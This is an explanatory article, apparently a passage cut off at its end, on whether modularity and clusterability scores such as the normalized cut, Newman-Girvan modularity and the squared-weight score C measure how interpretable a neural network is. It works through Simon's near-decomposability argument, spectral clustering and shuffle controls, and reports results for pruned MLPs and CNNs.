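# Modularity and clusterability scores as measures of how interpretable a neural network is

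## What is a modular neural network, and why might it be easier to understand?

A modular neural network is one whose units form groups, or modules, that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with the rest of the network. A clusterability or modularity score measures how cleanly a network divides in this way. Researchers compute these scores, and sometimes train networks to raise them, in the hope that people can understand a divisible network one module at a time. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) reason that someone analysing a modular system can inspect the function of each module and then combine the findings to understand the whole. The idea is plausible and much older than neural networks, but it depends on conditions that a trained network may not meet.

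### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small steps of the same kind, called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), returns zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0 has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4, because 6 minus 4 is 2. When the inputs are 1 and 4, the total is −2, so the activation is 0.

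Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A weight is something like the thickness of the wire between two neurons. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last layer gives one score per category. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a neural network as a sequence of affine maps (weighted sums plus constants) and non-linear maps, applied to lists of numbers.

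A network's weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them little by little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Developers design this process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

Developers can also train a network to have smaller or fewer weights. L1 regularization adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, while L2 regularization uses the sum of their squares. Squaring penalizes large weights heavily and tiny ones hardly at all, so L2 shrinks the large weights but seldom brings any to exactly zero. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate at every size, so it drives many weights to zero. Pruning deletes weights outright, usually the smallest, often with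 some further training so that the network can recover. Filan and colleagues pruned some of their networks until 90 percent of the weights were gone, because pressure to keep connections few is a plausible cause of modularity in living things. But a network with few connections isn't necessarily modular, because if the remaining connections are scattered evenly, they still link every part of the network to every other part.

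### What analysts want from a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other goal such as controlling it. The usual method is reverse engineering, which they break into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. When a test fails, analysts revise the hypotheses or the decomposition.

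Modularity matters for decomposing a network into parts, which has turned out to be hard. The parts that designers build in, such as neurons and layers, do not work well. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input (researchers call such neurons polysemantic), and whole layers are too coarse. Sharkey and colleagues describe the problem as how to carve a network "at its joints", and much depends on whether these natural divisions exist. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, mechanistic research is still confined to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. If large networks were modular, researchers might be able to study a whole network by applying the methods that work on fragments to one module at a time.

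### Connections and jobs

The word "module" covers two different properties, which a company can illustrate. Suppose a month of phone records shows clusters of employees who mostly call each other. These clusters are structural modules, and someone could find them from the records without knowing what the company does. Now suppose one cluster stays home for a week, and invoices stop but deliveries continue. The next week another cluster stays home, and deliveries stop but invoices continue. These two clusters are also functional modules, because each is needed for one job but not the other.

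A system can be modular in structure without being modular in function. For example, a firm might have two offices that seldom phone each other, but each does half of the invoicing and half of the deliveries. We could identify the two offices from the phone log, but not who does what.

Structural modularity is judged from a neural network's connections alone, without running the network. Functional modularity is judged from what the parts do. In a functionally modular network, damage to one part impairs one function and spares the others. *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) makes the same distinction and stresses that functional modules may or may not coincide with structural ones. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, it also lists four properties a functional module should have: it carries out only a sub-function of some larger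 function, responds only to certain kinds of input, can fail without disturbing other modules, and has restricted access to information outside itself. The connections alone can establish, at best, only the last of these.

Ablation, which some papers call lesioning, is the standard test of function. An experimenter switches off part of a network, for instance by setting the activations of a group of neurons to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. One ablation proves little, because a function can fail when something it depends on is damaged, just as cutting the power to a building stops the invoices. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares a second, while damage to another region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*,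 call this the gold standard for modularity, and note that researchers often settle for selectivity, meaning that they check which functions a neuron responds to without damaging anything. Selectivity is easier to test but gives weaker evidence. Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison by Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which you can read a car's speed from a picture of its speedometer but learn very little about what makes the car move. Béna and Goodman add that even double dissociations can mislead when each rests on a single lesion.

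The meaning of "functional" varies between papers. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses it for clusters that researchers find by correlating the activity of neurons. Correlated neurons may serve the same function, but researchers have to ablate them to find out.

### Near-decomposable systems

The argument that modular systems are easier to understand goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he looked for what complex systems as different as cells, firms and economies have in common. He argued that many of them are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions among their subsystems are weak but not negligible. In *The Architect of Complexity*, an introduction to a reprint of the paper, Levin counts modularity among the ideas that Simon combined.

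Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. A table of the heat flow rates between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles of the same room side by side, has all its large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal. The numbers outside the blocks are zero or very small. Simon states that in any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to describe the building's long-run behaviour.

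Put weights in place of heat flows, and the argument for modular networks runs like this:

1. Connections inside a module are much stronger than connections between modules.
2. So what happens in a module depends mostly on that module.
3. What does arrive from elsewhere can be summed up in a few quantities, as one thermometer sums up a room.
4. An analyst can therefore study the modules one by one, and afterwards study how their summaries affect each other.
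5. This is much less work than studying all the units together.

Dividing a network into modules reduces the number of interactions an analyst might have to check. Among 100 units there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If the units form ten separate modules of 10, the analyst only has to check the 45 pairs within each module, or 450 in total. If the modules are only nearly separate, the analyst can add one check for each of the 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495. The reduction is greater in larger networks. With 1,000 units there are 499,500 pairs, but a hundred nearly separate modules of 10 need only 9,450 checks.

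Units can also act in combinations larger than pairs, which makes the problem harder. Simon describes a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials separately and needs about 500. Because the dials can be solved independently, the settings to search add up across dials instead of multiplying. Most of the hope for modular networks comes from this effect of independence.

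### What the argument assumes

The 4,500 pairs can be ignored only if the modules interact weakly, and Simon wrote that vanishingly few of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable in this way. Natural systems often are, which he explained by arguing that complex things evolve much faster when they can form out of stable smaller things. He imagines two watchmakers who are both interrupted as they work. One builds each watch of a thousand parts in a single go, and the other builds it from subassemblies of about ten parts that hold together when he puts them down. With a one percent chance of interruption at each part, the first man takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Ordinary neural network training has no obvious counterpart to this, because the algorithm adjusts all the weights together and no stable subassemblies have to exist along the way. Simon's argument therefore gives no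 reason to assume that trained networks are nearly decomposable, and we have to measure whether they are.

A weak connection can also carry a strong influence. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on Simon's later work, names non-linearity as a problem for the near-decomposability view, and neural networks are non-linear by design. In Béna and Goodman's experimental task, a network sees two digits and must report one of them, and which one depends on whether the digits match in being both odd or both even. Two modules can solve this by reading one digit each and exchanging a single bit, yet flipping that bit can change the answer. Also, unlike the system in the heat example, a network that computes its output in one pass from first layer to last never settles into an equilibrium, so Simon's theorem about the short and long run does not strictly apply to it, though it is still a decent analogy.

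The argument also depends on each module being simple once isolated. A large module may still be complex. Dividing 100 units into one module of 91 and nine single units leaves 4,095 of the 4,950 pairs of units inside the large module, so the division simplifies very little. But small modules can also be hard to understand, even once isolated. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

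Finally, the analyst has to be able to find the boundaries. Simon's rooms have visible walls, but a network is only a large table of weights in no helpful order, so the analyst must infer a grouping. Neurons may also be the wrong things to group, because a network may use superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates the idea with three colours and two neurons. The two activations locate a point in a plane, and each colour gets a direction in that plane. If the three directions are equally spaced, a reading along the red direction also includes minus one half of any blue that is present, which is called interference. A ReLU turns this negative false reading into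 zero, so interference does little harm when colours rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates superposition in small ReLU networks and leaves open how far the finding applies to real ones.

Modules are harder to find when neurons are shared, because a shared neuron may carry one feature for each of two jobs and so belong to no single group. The same thing can happen without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that even features that do not overlap will make neurons polysemantic if their directions are rotated away from the neurons. An analyst who only sorts neurons might therefore miss modules that exist. Simon raised a similar worry about science in general. He thought that complex systems without modular structure may largely escape our understanding, and so the world may look more orderly to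 us than it is.

### What a score would have to do

Ease of understanding is hard to measure, so people measure other properties as proxies for it. A clusterability score is a fairly indirect proxy. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, study an intermediate property, local specialization, which is the degree to which particular groups of neurons perform comprehensible sub-tasks. Checking this directly would require a person to judge every group, which does not scale. So they imagine an ideal network in which every sub-task is necessary for the overall task, only one group performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one. In such a network, removing a group should hurt performance, and the neurons within a group should respond to related features. A computer can test for both effects, but they are only proxies for local specialization.

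At a minimum, networks with higher clusterability scores should be easier to analyse. Testing this requires a measure of ease that does not depend on the score, and *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that the field has no accepted metrics for how faithful, complete or useful an explanation is. A fair test also has to rule out a common cause. For example, a heavily pruned network might score well and be easy to analyse simply because it is smaller.

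The score should also stay linked to interpretability when developers train networks to raise it, which is a harder requirement. A network's score can improve without any change in what the network computes. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming connection from its own module and one outgoing connection to another module, each with weight 1. If the incoming weight and the neuron's bias are multiplied by ten and the outgoing weight is divided by ten, the network computes the same function, but the share of the neuron's connection weight that leaves the module falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent. Filan and colleagues normalize the weights when they train for clusterability, to make sure the result is meaningful.

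That precaution addresses a known problem, but others may arise during training. Interpretability researchers have already seen sparsity, a promising proxy, become less reliable when it is optimized. Many of their methods look for descriptions of a network in which only a few features are active at any time, on the assumption that sparser descriptions are easier to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from several known failures that this assumption fails when the optimization is strong enough. They suggest that another proxy might do better, but that perhaps none will be sufficient.

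## How is a clusterability score computed?

To score a trained network, researchers turn it into a graph, divide the graph into clusters with an algorithm, and measure how much connection weight runs between the clusters. Filan and colleagues use a clustering method that Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik published in 2000 for dividing images into regions. Other scores use a different formula or algorithm but follow the same general steps.

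### From network to graph

A weighted graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, each with a number for its strength. For a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each layer connects fully to the next, Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and output scores. An edge joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so −0.9 counts as much as +0.9. The graph leaves out biases (the constants that neurons add) and neurons whose connections have all been pruned.

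Convolutional networks (CNNs) need different treatment because they slide small filters across an image, applying the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where some pattern occurs, and Filan and colleagues make each channel a single node. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link them. The graph omits the input layer and the final fully connected layers, and its edge weights include the rescaling that batch normalization (a standard step that keeps activations in a steady range) applies to each channel.

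Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

It is easy to see that a belongs with c and b with d, but trying every possible grouping would take far too long in a network with thousands of neurons.

### Finding the clusters

The usual algorithm is spectral clustering. It starts from each node's degree, which is the total weight of its edges (1.0 for all four neurons in the example). Let A be the table of edge weights between all pairs of nodes, and let D be a table with the degrees along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. Dividing each row of L by the corresponding node's degree gives the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L.

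Suppose we give every node a number. For each edge, we square the difference between the numbers at its two ends and multiply by the edge's weight. We add up the results and divide by the sum of the squared numbers, each multiplied by its node's degree. This ratio is low when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that the numberings with the lowest ratios are the first eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix multiplies by a single factor, called the eigenvalue, and here the eigenvalue equals the ratio.

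The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, 0, gives every node the same number, so it can't tell nodes apart. In the example, the eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue gives +1 to a and c and −1 to b and d. Only the two weak edges join nodes with different numbers, and each adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, so the eigenvalue is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. The other two eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 2.

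The algorithm keeps the first k eigenvectors, where k is the number of clusters the researcher wants, and uses them as coordinates for the neurons. With k = 2, neurons a and c are both at (1, 1), while b and d are at (1, −1). The k-means algorithm then groups nearby points. It places k centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its points until nothing changes. The result can depend on where the centres start, so Filan and colleagues ran k-means from 10 random starts, and from 100 for large image classifiers, whose clusterings were less stable.

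### The normalized cut

Once it has clusters, the procedure can compute the score. The volume of a cluster is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The normalized cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each cluster's volume that leaves it:

n-cut = Σ (weight of the edges leaving cluster i) / (volume of cluster i)

Cluster {a, c} has a volume of 2.0, and the edges leaving it, ad and bc, weigh 0.2 in total, so the share of its volume that leaves is 0.1. The share for {b, d} is also 0.1, and the n-cut is the sum of the two, 0.2. If all four weights were 0.5, half of each cluster's volume would leave it and the n-cut would be 1.0. A low n-cut means a clusterable network. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the n-cut, but rescaling individual neurons does. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the work by Filan and colleagues, notes that definitions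 of the n-cut differ by a factor of two, so published values may not be directly comparable.

N-cut divides by volume because minimizing only the weight between clusters often cuts one node off from everything else, as Gallier (2013) explains in *Notes on Elementary Spectral Graph Theory*. For example, isolating a pruned neuron with a single connection of weight 0.01 would cut the least weight, only 0.01. But that connection is the neuron's entire volume, so isolating the neuron adds 0.01/0.01 = 1.0 to the n-cut, the most that any one cluster can add.

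The n-cut can also be interpreted as a probability. Suppose we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to it, with heavier edges more likely. Filan and colleagues show that the chance of this edge leading out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. In the example, it is 0.2 / 2, or 10 percent.

In a graph with no structure, an edge is as likely to lead to one part of the graph as to any other part of equal volume. If the graph is divided into k equal clusters, about (k − 1)/k of each cluster's edge weight therefore leads to other clusters, and the n-cut, which is the sum of these shares, is about k − 1. Unequal clusters give the same total, because the fractions of edge weight that stay inside them still add up to about 1. An unstructured graph therefore has an n-cut of about 1 when k = 2, but about 11 with the k = 12 that Filan and colleagues use.

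Real networks score below k − 1 even before training. The untrained MLPs of Filan and colleagues, for example, scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Random weights are uneven by chance, which the algorithm can use to find a lower n-cut, and the layers themselves give the graph some structure. If a cluster consists of two whole adjacent layers in the middle of a deep network, every edge between them stays inside the cluster, and the edges that leave it account for only about half of its volume. This may be why VGG, a much deeper CNN, scored only about 8.5 before training. It is also a reason not to compare the n-cuts of different architectures directly.

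The n-cut of 0.2 in the example equals the second eigenvalue because the two quantities are related. Von Luxburg shows that finding the best two-way n-cut amounts to finding the numbering with the lowest penalty among those that use only two values, one for each cluster. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Spectral clustering drops the two-value restriction, solves the resulting easier problem, and uses k-means to turn the answer into clusters.

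The shortcut can miss the best clusters, and von Luxburg warns that there is no guarantee on the quality of the result. In her example, which uses a related score that divides by the number of nodes, the algorithm cuts a ladder-shaped graph lengthwise through many rungs when two cuts across it would do. For two-way n-cuts, *Approximating Spectral Clustering via Sampling* (2019) gives a bound for a version that splits the nodes at a threshold on the second eigenvector. If the best split lets 1 percent of a cluster's weight escape on average, this version finds one that lets at most 20 percent escape. The bound is loose, and a reported n-cut is best read as an upper limit because the network may have a better division that the algorithm missed.

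### Modularity Q and the score C

Network scientists more often use modularity Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004). They started from the share of edges that fall inside clusters, but this share alone is a poor guide, because putting every node into one big cluster gives a perfect 1. So Q subtracts the share that would fall inside if the edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree:

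Q = Σ [ eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)² ]

Here eᵢ is the edge weight inside cluster i, dᵢ is the cluster's volume, and m is the total edge weight of the graph. In the example, m is 2.0 and each of the two clusters contributes 0.9/2 − (2/4)² = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, so Q is 0.4. If all the weights were 0.5, each cluster would contribute 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and Q would be 0.

When the clusters have equal volumes, Q = (k − 1 − n-cut)/k, so Q and n-cut contain the same information. Here k − 1 is the n-cut of a network with no cluster structure. The two scores are no longer equivalent when clusters differ in size, because n-cut weights every cluster equally while Q gives larger clusters more weight. Filan and colleagues found n-cuts near zero in some networks trained with L2 regularization. Small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest, and each group lowered the n-cut as much as a large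 module would have. The researchers retrained those networks because they judged that the score did not reflect the bulk of the network. Q can be low in such a case. If eleven isolated groups each hold 0.1 percent of the volume and one cluster holds the rest, the n-cut is 0, the best possible score, but Q is only about 0.02, close to its value for a network with no structure.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, wanted a score that they could also use as a training target. Their score C applies to one layer of weights at a time. They assign the neurons on both sides of the layer to k clusters and compute

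C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

They considered Q but rejected it because the version they looked at treats each connection as either present or absent. They wanted a score that works for weights of any size and penalizes large weights between clusters more heavily than small ones. Squaring the weights does this, and it also stops positive and negative weights from cancelling out.

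Squaring also makes the example look much more clustered. The two weights inside the clusters are 0.9 each, and their squares add up to 1.62. The two weights between clusters are 0.1 each, and their squares add up to 0.02. C is therefore 1.62/1.64, or 0.988, although 10 percent of the connection weight crosses between clusters. The score is this high because squaring turns the 9 to 1 ratio of inside to outside weights into 81 to 1.

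| | n-cut | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.988 |
| Example, all weights 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| k equal clusters, no structure | k − 1 | 0 | 1/k |
| k equal clusters, fully separate | 0 | 1 − 1/k | 1 |

Squaring matters most when many weak connections cross a boundary. For example, a neuron might have one connection of weight 1 inside its cluster and a hundred of weight 0.1 to other clusters. The outside connections make up 10/11 of its total absolute weight but only half of its total squared weight. The activations determine which measure describes the neuron better, but none of these scores use them. If the hundred inputs vary independently and by similar amounts, they largely cancel, and their combined effect is about as large as that of the single inside connection. If they rise and fall together, their effects add up, and the neuron depends mostly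 on other clusters. Because C is the same in both cases, a C of 0.988 is weaker evidence of separation than it seems.

C also has no built-in baseline, so a single cluster containing everything would score a perfect 1. Newman and Girvan designed Q to avoid this flaw. Golechha and colleagues avoid it by fixing the number of clusters, k, in advance and, in training, making the clusters equal in size, so that C can be compared with a chance level of 1/k.

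### Comparing a network with its shuffles

Uneven weights let an algorithm find clusters even when the large weights are placed at random, so comparing an n-cut with k − 1 isn't enough. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, which is how low the n-cut is, from relative clusterability, which is how low it is compared with shuffled copies of the same network. They shuffle the entries in each layer's weight matrix, rebuild the graph, cluster it again and compute the new n-cut. They do this 50 times for a typical network. For a CNN, they shuffle the edge weights between channels instead. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including the zeros, but they connect different neurons.

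Two statistics compare the network's n-cut with those of shuffled versions. The p-value estimates how often a shuffled network would have an n-cut as low as the real one's. The standard estimate counts the shuffles with an n-cut at least as low, adds one, and divides by the number of shuffles plus one. With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, which a network gets when its n-cut is lower than all of theirs. The Z-score is the network's n-cut minus the shuffles' average, divided by their standard deviation. If the shuffles average 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a network at 9.7 has a Z-score of −3. That would be a clear result statistically, but the n-cut is only 3 percent lower, and neither statistic shows that a network divides cleanly.

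Shuffling the four-neuron network's weights, two of 0.9 and two of 0.1, can arrange them in the table in six ways. In two of these, the large weights share neither a row nor a column, and the n-cut is again 0.2. In the other four, one neuron has both large weights, and no two-way split scores below about 1.05. So a third of all shuffles do as well as the original. The network is very clusterable in absolute terms, but there is no evidence that its weights were arranged by anything other than chance. Larger networks can give much stronger evidence because their weights can be arranged in many more ways.

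The comparison can show different things depending on what the shuffle keeps fixed. Shuffling a whole layer changes the degrees of its neurons, whereas the baseline in Q preserves them. It also moves the zeros in a pruned network, so a low p-value could come from which connections survived pruning or from how strong they are. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* separates these explanations with a stricter test that shuffles only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections fixed.

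### Choosing the number of clusters

In spectral clustering, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. If k is 12, the algorithm has to group some modules together in a network that has forty, and split modules up in a network that has three. A network without structure has an n-cut of k − 1, so scores computed with different values of k aren't comparable.

Filan and colleagues checked their choice of 12 clusters by repeating an experiment on pruned MLPs with 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters, comparing each network with 320 shuffles. The pattern held with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but no network was significantly clusterable with 2. They conjecture that their results hold for any k that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons. That seems reasonable for testing whether some structure exists, but it doesn't help an analyst decide how many modules to look for.

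The eigenvalues can help an analyst choose the number of clusters, k. Von Luxburg proves that a graph with k completely separate pieces has exactly k zero eigenvalues. When the pieces are only nearly separate, a common rule is to choose the k after which the eigenvalues jump. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2, so the rule gives k = 2. With all weights at 0.5, they are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which does not indicate two clusters. The rule works best when the clusters are already obvious.

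### Known faults of graph clustering

Researchers can search for the division with the highest Q without choosing k in advance, but that division can miss clear modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), give the example of thirty groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node links to every other node in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into pairs gives 0.888, so maximizing Q does not recover the thirty groups.

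The fault comes from the baseline. The ring has 330 links and each group has a volume of 22, so random placement would put 22 × 22 / 660, or about 0.73, links between any two groups. Neighbouring groups share one link, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. As a network grows, the expected number shrinks, and even a single link counts as evidence that two groups belong together. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that Q can merge two modules when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the network. With a million links, that is about 700. Modules with more links to their surroundings can be merged at much larger sizes.

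This resolution limit may be less serious for some neural networks. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that the limit vanishes in a similar ring when the same weight between groups is spread evenly over all pairs of groups. An unpruned layer has a small weight between almost every pair of neurons, so it probably resembles this case more than the original ring, while a heavily pruned network is closer to the ring. Good and colleagues also object that the baseline lets an edge join any two nodes, which real systems rarely allow. A layered network doesn't allow it, since its edges only run between adjacent layers. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) cites versions of Q that network scientists have developed for two-sided and directed networks.

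High scores can also arise by chance. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2 percent, there are about 400 links. A random division into seven equal modules puts about 8 links inside each module, but the best division typically puts about 36 inside each, for a Q of roughly 0.49. A common rule of thumb, which Fortunato and Barthélemy repeat, is that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 is a clear sign of modules. The random graph exceeds that threshold because there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that at least one is bound to score high.

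Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers must always compare modularity with a random case, as the shuffle control does for n-cut. By their formula, chance produces a lower Q in denser graphs, and only about a quarter as much with eight times as many links per node. The control therefore matters most for pruned networks, which are sparse. Even with a control, values of Q from different networks are hard to compare, because the maximum depends on the network's size and number of modules. A network of two completely separate halves scores 0.5, while one of twenty completely separate modules scores 0.95.

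For interpretability, the most serious fault may be that many different divisions score almost equally well. Good and colleagues consider a network of k sparsely connected modules of about equal size. Merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 when k is 20. The modules can be merged in at least 2^(k−1) ways, which is about half a million for 20 modules, and in up to about 52 trillion ways if every module connects to every other. The best division therefore becomes harder to find as the number of modules grows. In three metabolic networks (maps of the chemical reactions in a cell), high-scoring divisions differed even in which nodes made up the largest modules.

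Good and colleagues expect other clustering methods to also find many different divisions with nearly equal scores, because the problem isn't specific to Q. It does little harm to the score itself, since the competing divisions all score about the same. But an analyst who wants to study a network one module at a time needs the division, and a second run of the algorithm might return a different one. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for brain researchers, recommends consensus clustering, which collects many good divisions and searches for clusters that represent the whole collection. Groups that recur across runs are better candidates for study than the clusters from any single run, though they still might not do a distinct job.

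## Are trained networks more clusterable than chance?

Trained networks are often more clusterable than chance, but usually not by much. The result depends heavily on the network type and training method.

### Early measurements

The first studies looked for clusters without measuring how much clustering would arise by chance. For *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino generated data with three small, independent networks, merged it, and trained a single network with 45 neurons per layer to reproduce all of it. Neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other, so the researchers grouped neurons that had similar connections to the layers before and after. The groups matched the three original networks. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), by the same researchers, repeats the result with an extra hidden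 layer. A specialized method is useful for layered networks because a standard algorithm for maximizing Q tends to split up modules that run through several layers, as *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) illustrates.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether more modular networks perform better. On a smaller version of the artificial data, networks with a higher Q made smaller errors on new examples, with correlations of around −0.6 in several settings. On real data about 1,905 Japanese municipalities, the correlation was only −0.03. The method can evidently find modules that exist, but we can't infer from this how modular an ordinary network is. Filan and colleagues point out that these studies never compared trained networks with untrained or shuffled ones.

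*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* made that comparison with four clusters and 320 shuffles per network. It tested pruned MLPs trained on three small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). With no special regularization, 7 of 10 MNIST networks and all 10 Fashion-MNIST networks had lower n-cuts than every one of their shuffles. Only 1 of 10 CIFAR-10 networks did, and 5 were less clusterable than all their shuffles. Even where networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, the difference was modest. The average n-cut on MNIST was 2.00 for the networks and 2.04 for their shuffles, and the paper calls its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

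### Multi-layer perceptrons

Filan and colleagues replaced that study with a larger one. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and they trained five networks in each condition. They scored each network just before pruning and again after pruning away 90 percent of its weights, using 12 clusters and 50 shuffles. Before training, the n-cuts were 10.2 to 10.4. These are the averages for the digit networks:

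| | n-cut before pruning | Their shuffles | Beat all 50 | n-cut after pruning | Their shuffles | Beat all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. Networks trained with dropout were more clusterable than unregularized ones, although we might expect dropout to spread connections out and make them less so. Their n-cuts were lower, and also further below those of their shuffles. The same was true for clothing, where the pruned dropout networks had an average n-cut of 8.11, compared with 9.13 for their shuffles.

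Before pruning, L1 and L2 regularization made networks more clusterable in absolute terms (lower n-cut), but they lowered the n-cuts of the shuffles even more. The L1 networks therefore did far worse than their shuffles, probably because scattering a few large weights at random leaves small groups of neurons nearly disconnected from the rest, and each such group lowers the n-cut. After pruning, the L1 networks were hardly more clusterable than untrained ones. The L2 networks were slightly more clusterable than unregularized ones in absolute terms, but only three of five beat all their shuffles.

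Training might produce clusters even if a network learns nothing. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Before pruning, these networks were no more clusterable than untrained ones, even after 1,000 passes through the data. After pruning, they scored about the same as their shuffled versions. The researchers then cut the number of images to 3,000 and trained for longer, so that networks without dropout could memorize every label. All ten of these networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. Clusterability thus seems to come with learning, but memorizing noise is enough to produce it, so it is weaker evidence that a network has divided its task in any meaningful way.

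Pruning also contributes to clusterability. Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights of some representative pruned networks. These copies were more clusterable than copies with all their weights shuffled, but less clusterable than the real networks. Clusterability therefore depends on both which connections survive pruning and how strong they are.

### Convolutional networks

The results for MLPs mostly do not hold for CNNs. Filan and colleagues trained small CNNs, with three convolutional layers of 64 channels, on the same digit and clothing images. After pruning, none of the 40 networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Before pruning, all ten networks trained with L2 regularization were, and by a wide margin. The digit networks among them averaged 8.05, compared with 10.25 for their shuffles, where lower means more clusterable. Only 3 of the other 30 unpruned networks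 were more clusterable than all their shuffles. L2 therefore had nearly the opposite effect on these CNNs from its effect on MLPs, and the researchers describe the effects of L1 and L2 as irregular.

They also trained VGG networks, which are much deeper, on CIFAR-10. Only 10 of the 50 networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled versions, and nine of those were trained with both pruning and dropout. Networks trained with both had an average n-cut of 6.3 without L2 and 6.1 with it, more than 20 percent below the shuffled networks' average of about 8. This is one of the widest gaps in the study, but it depends on an unusual training method, since developers often use dropout but seldom prune.

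Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did better:

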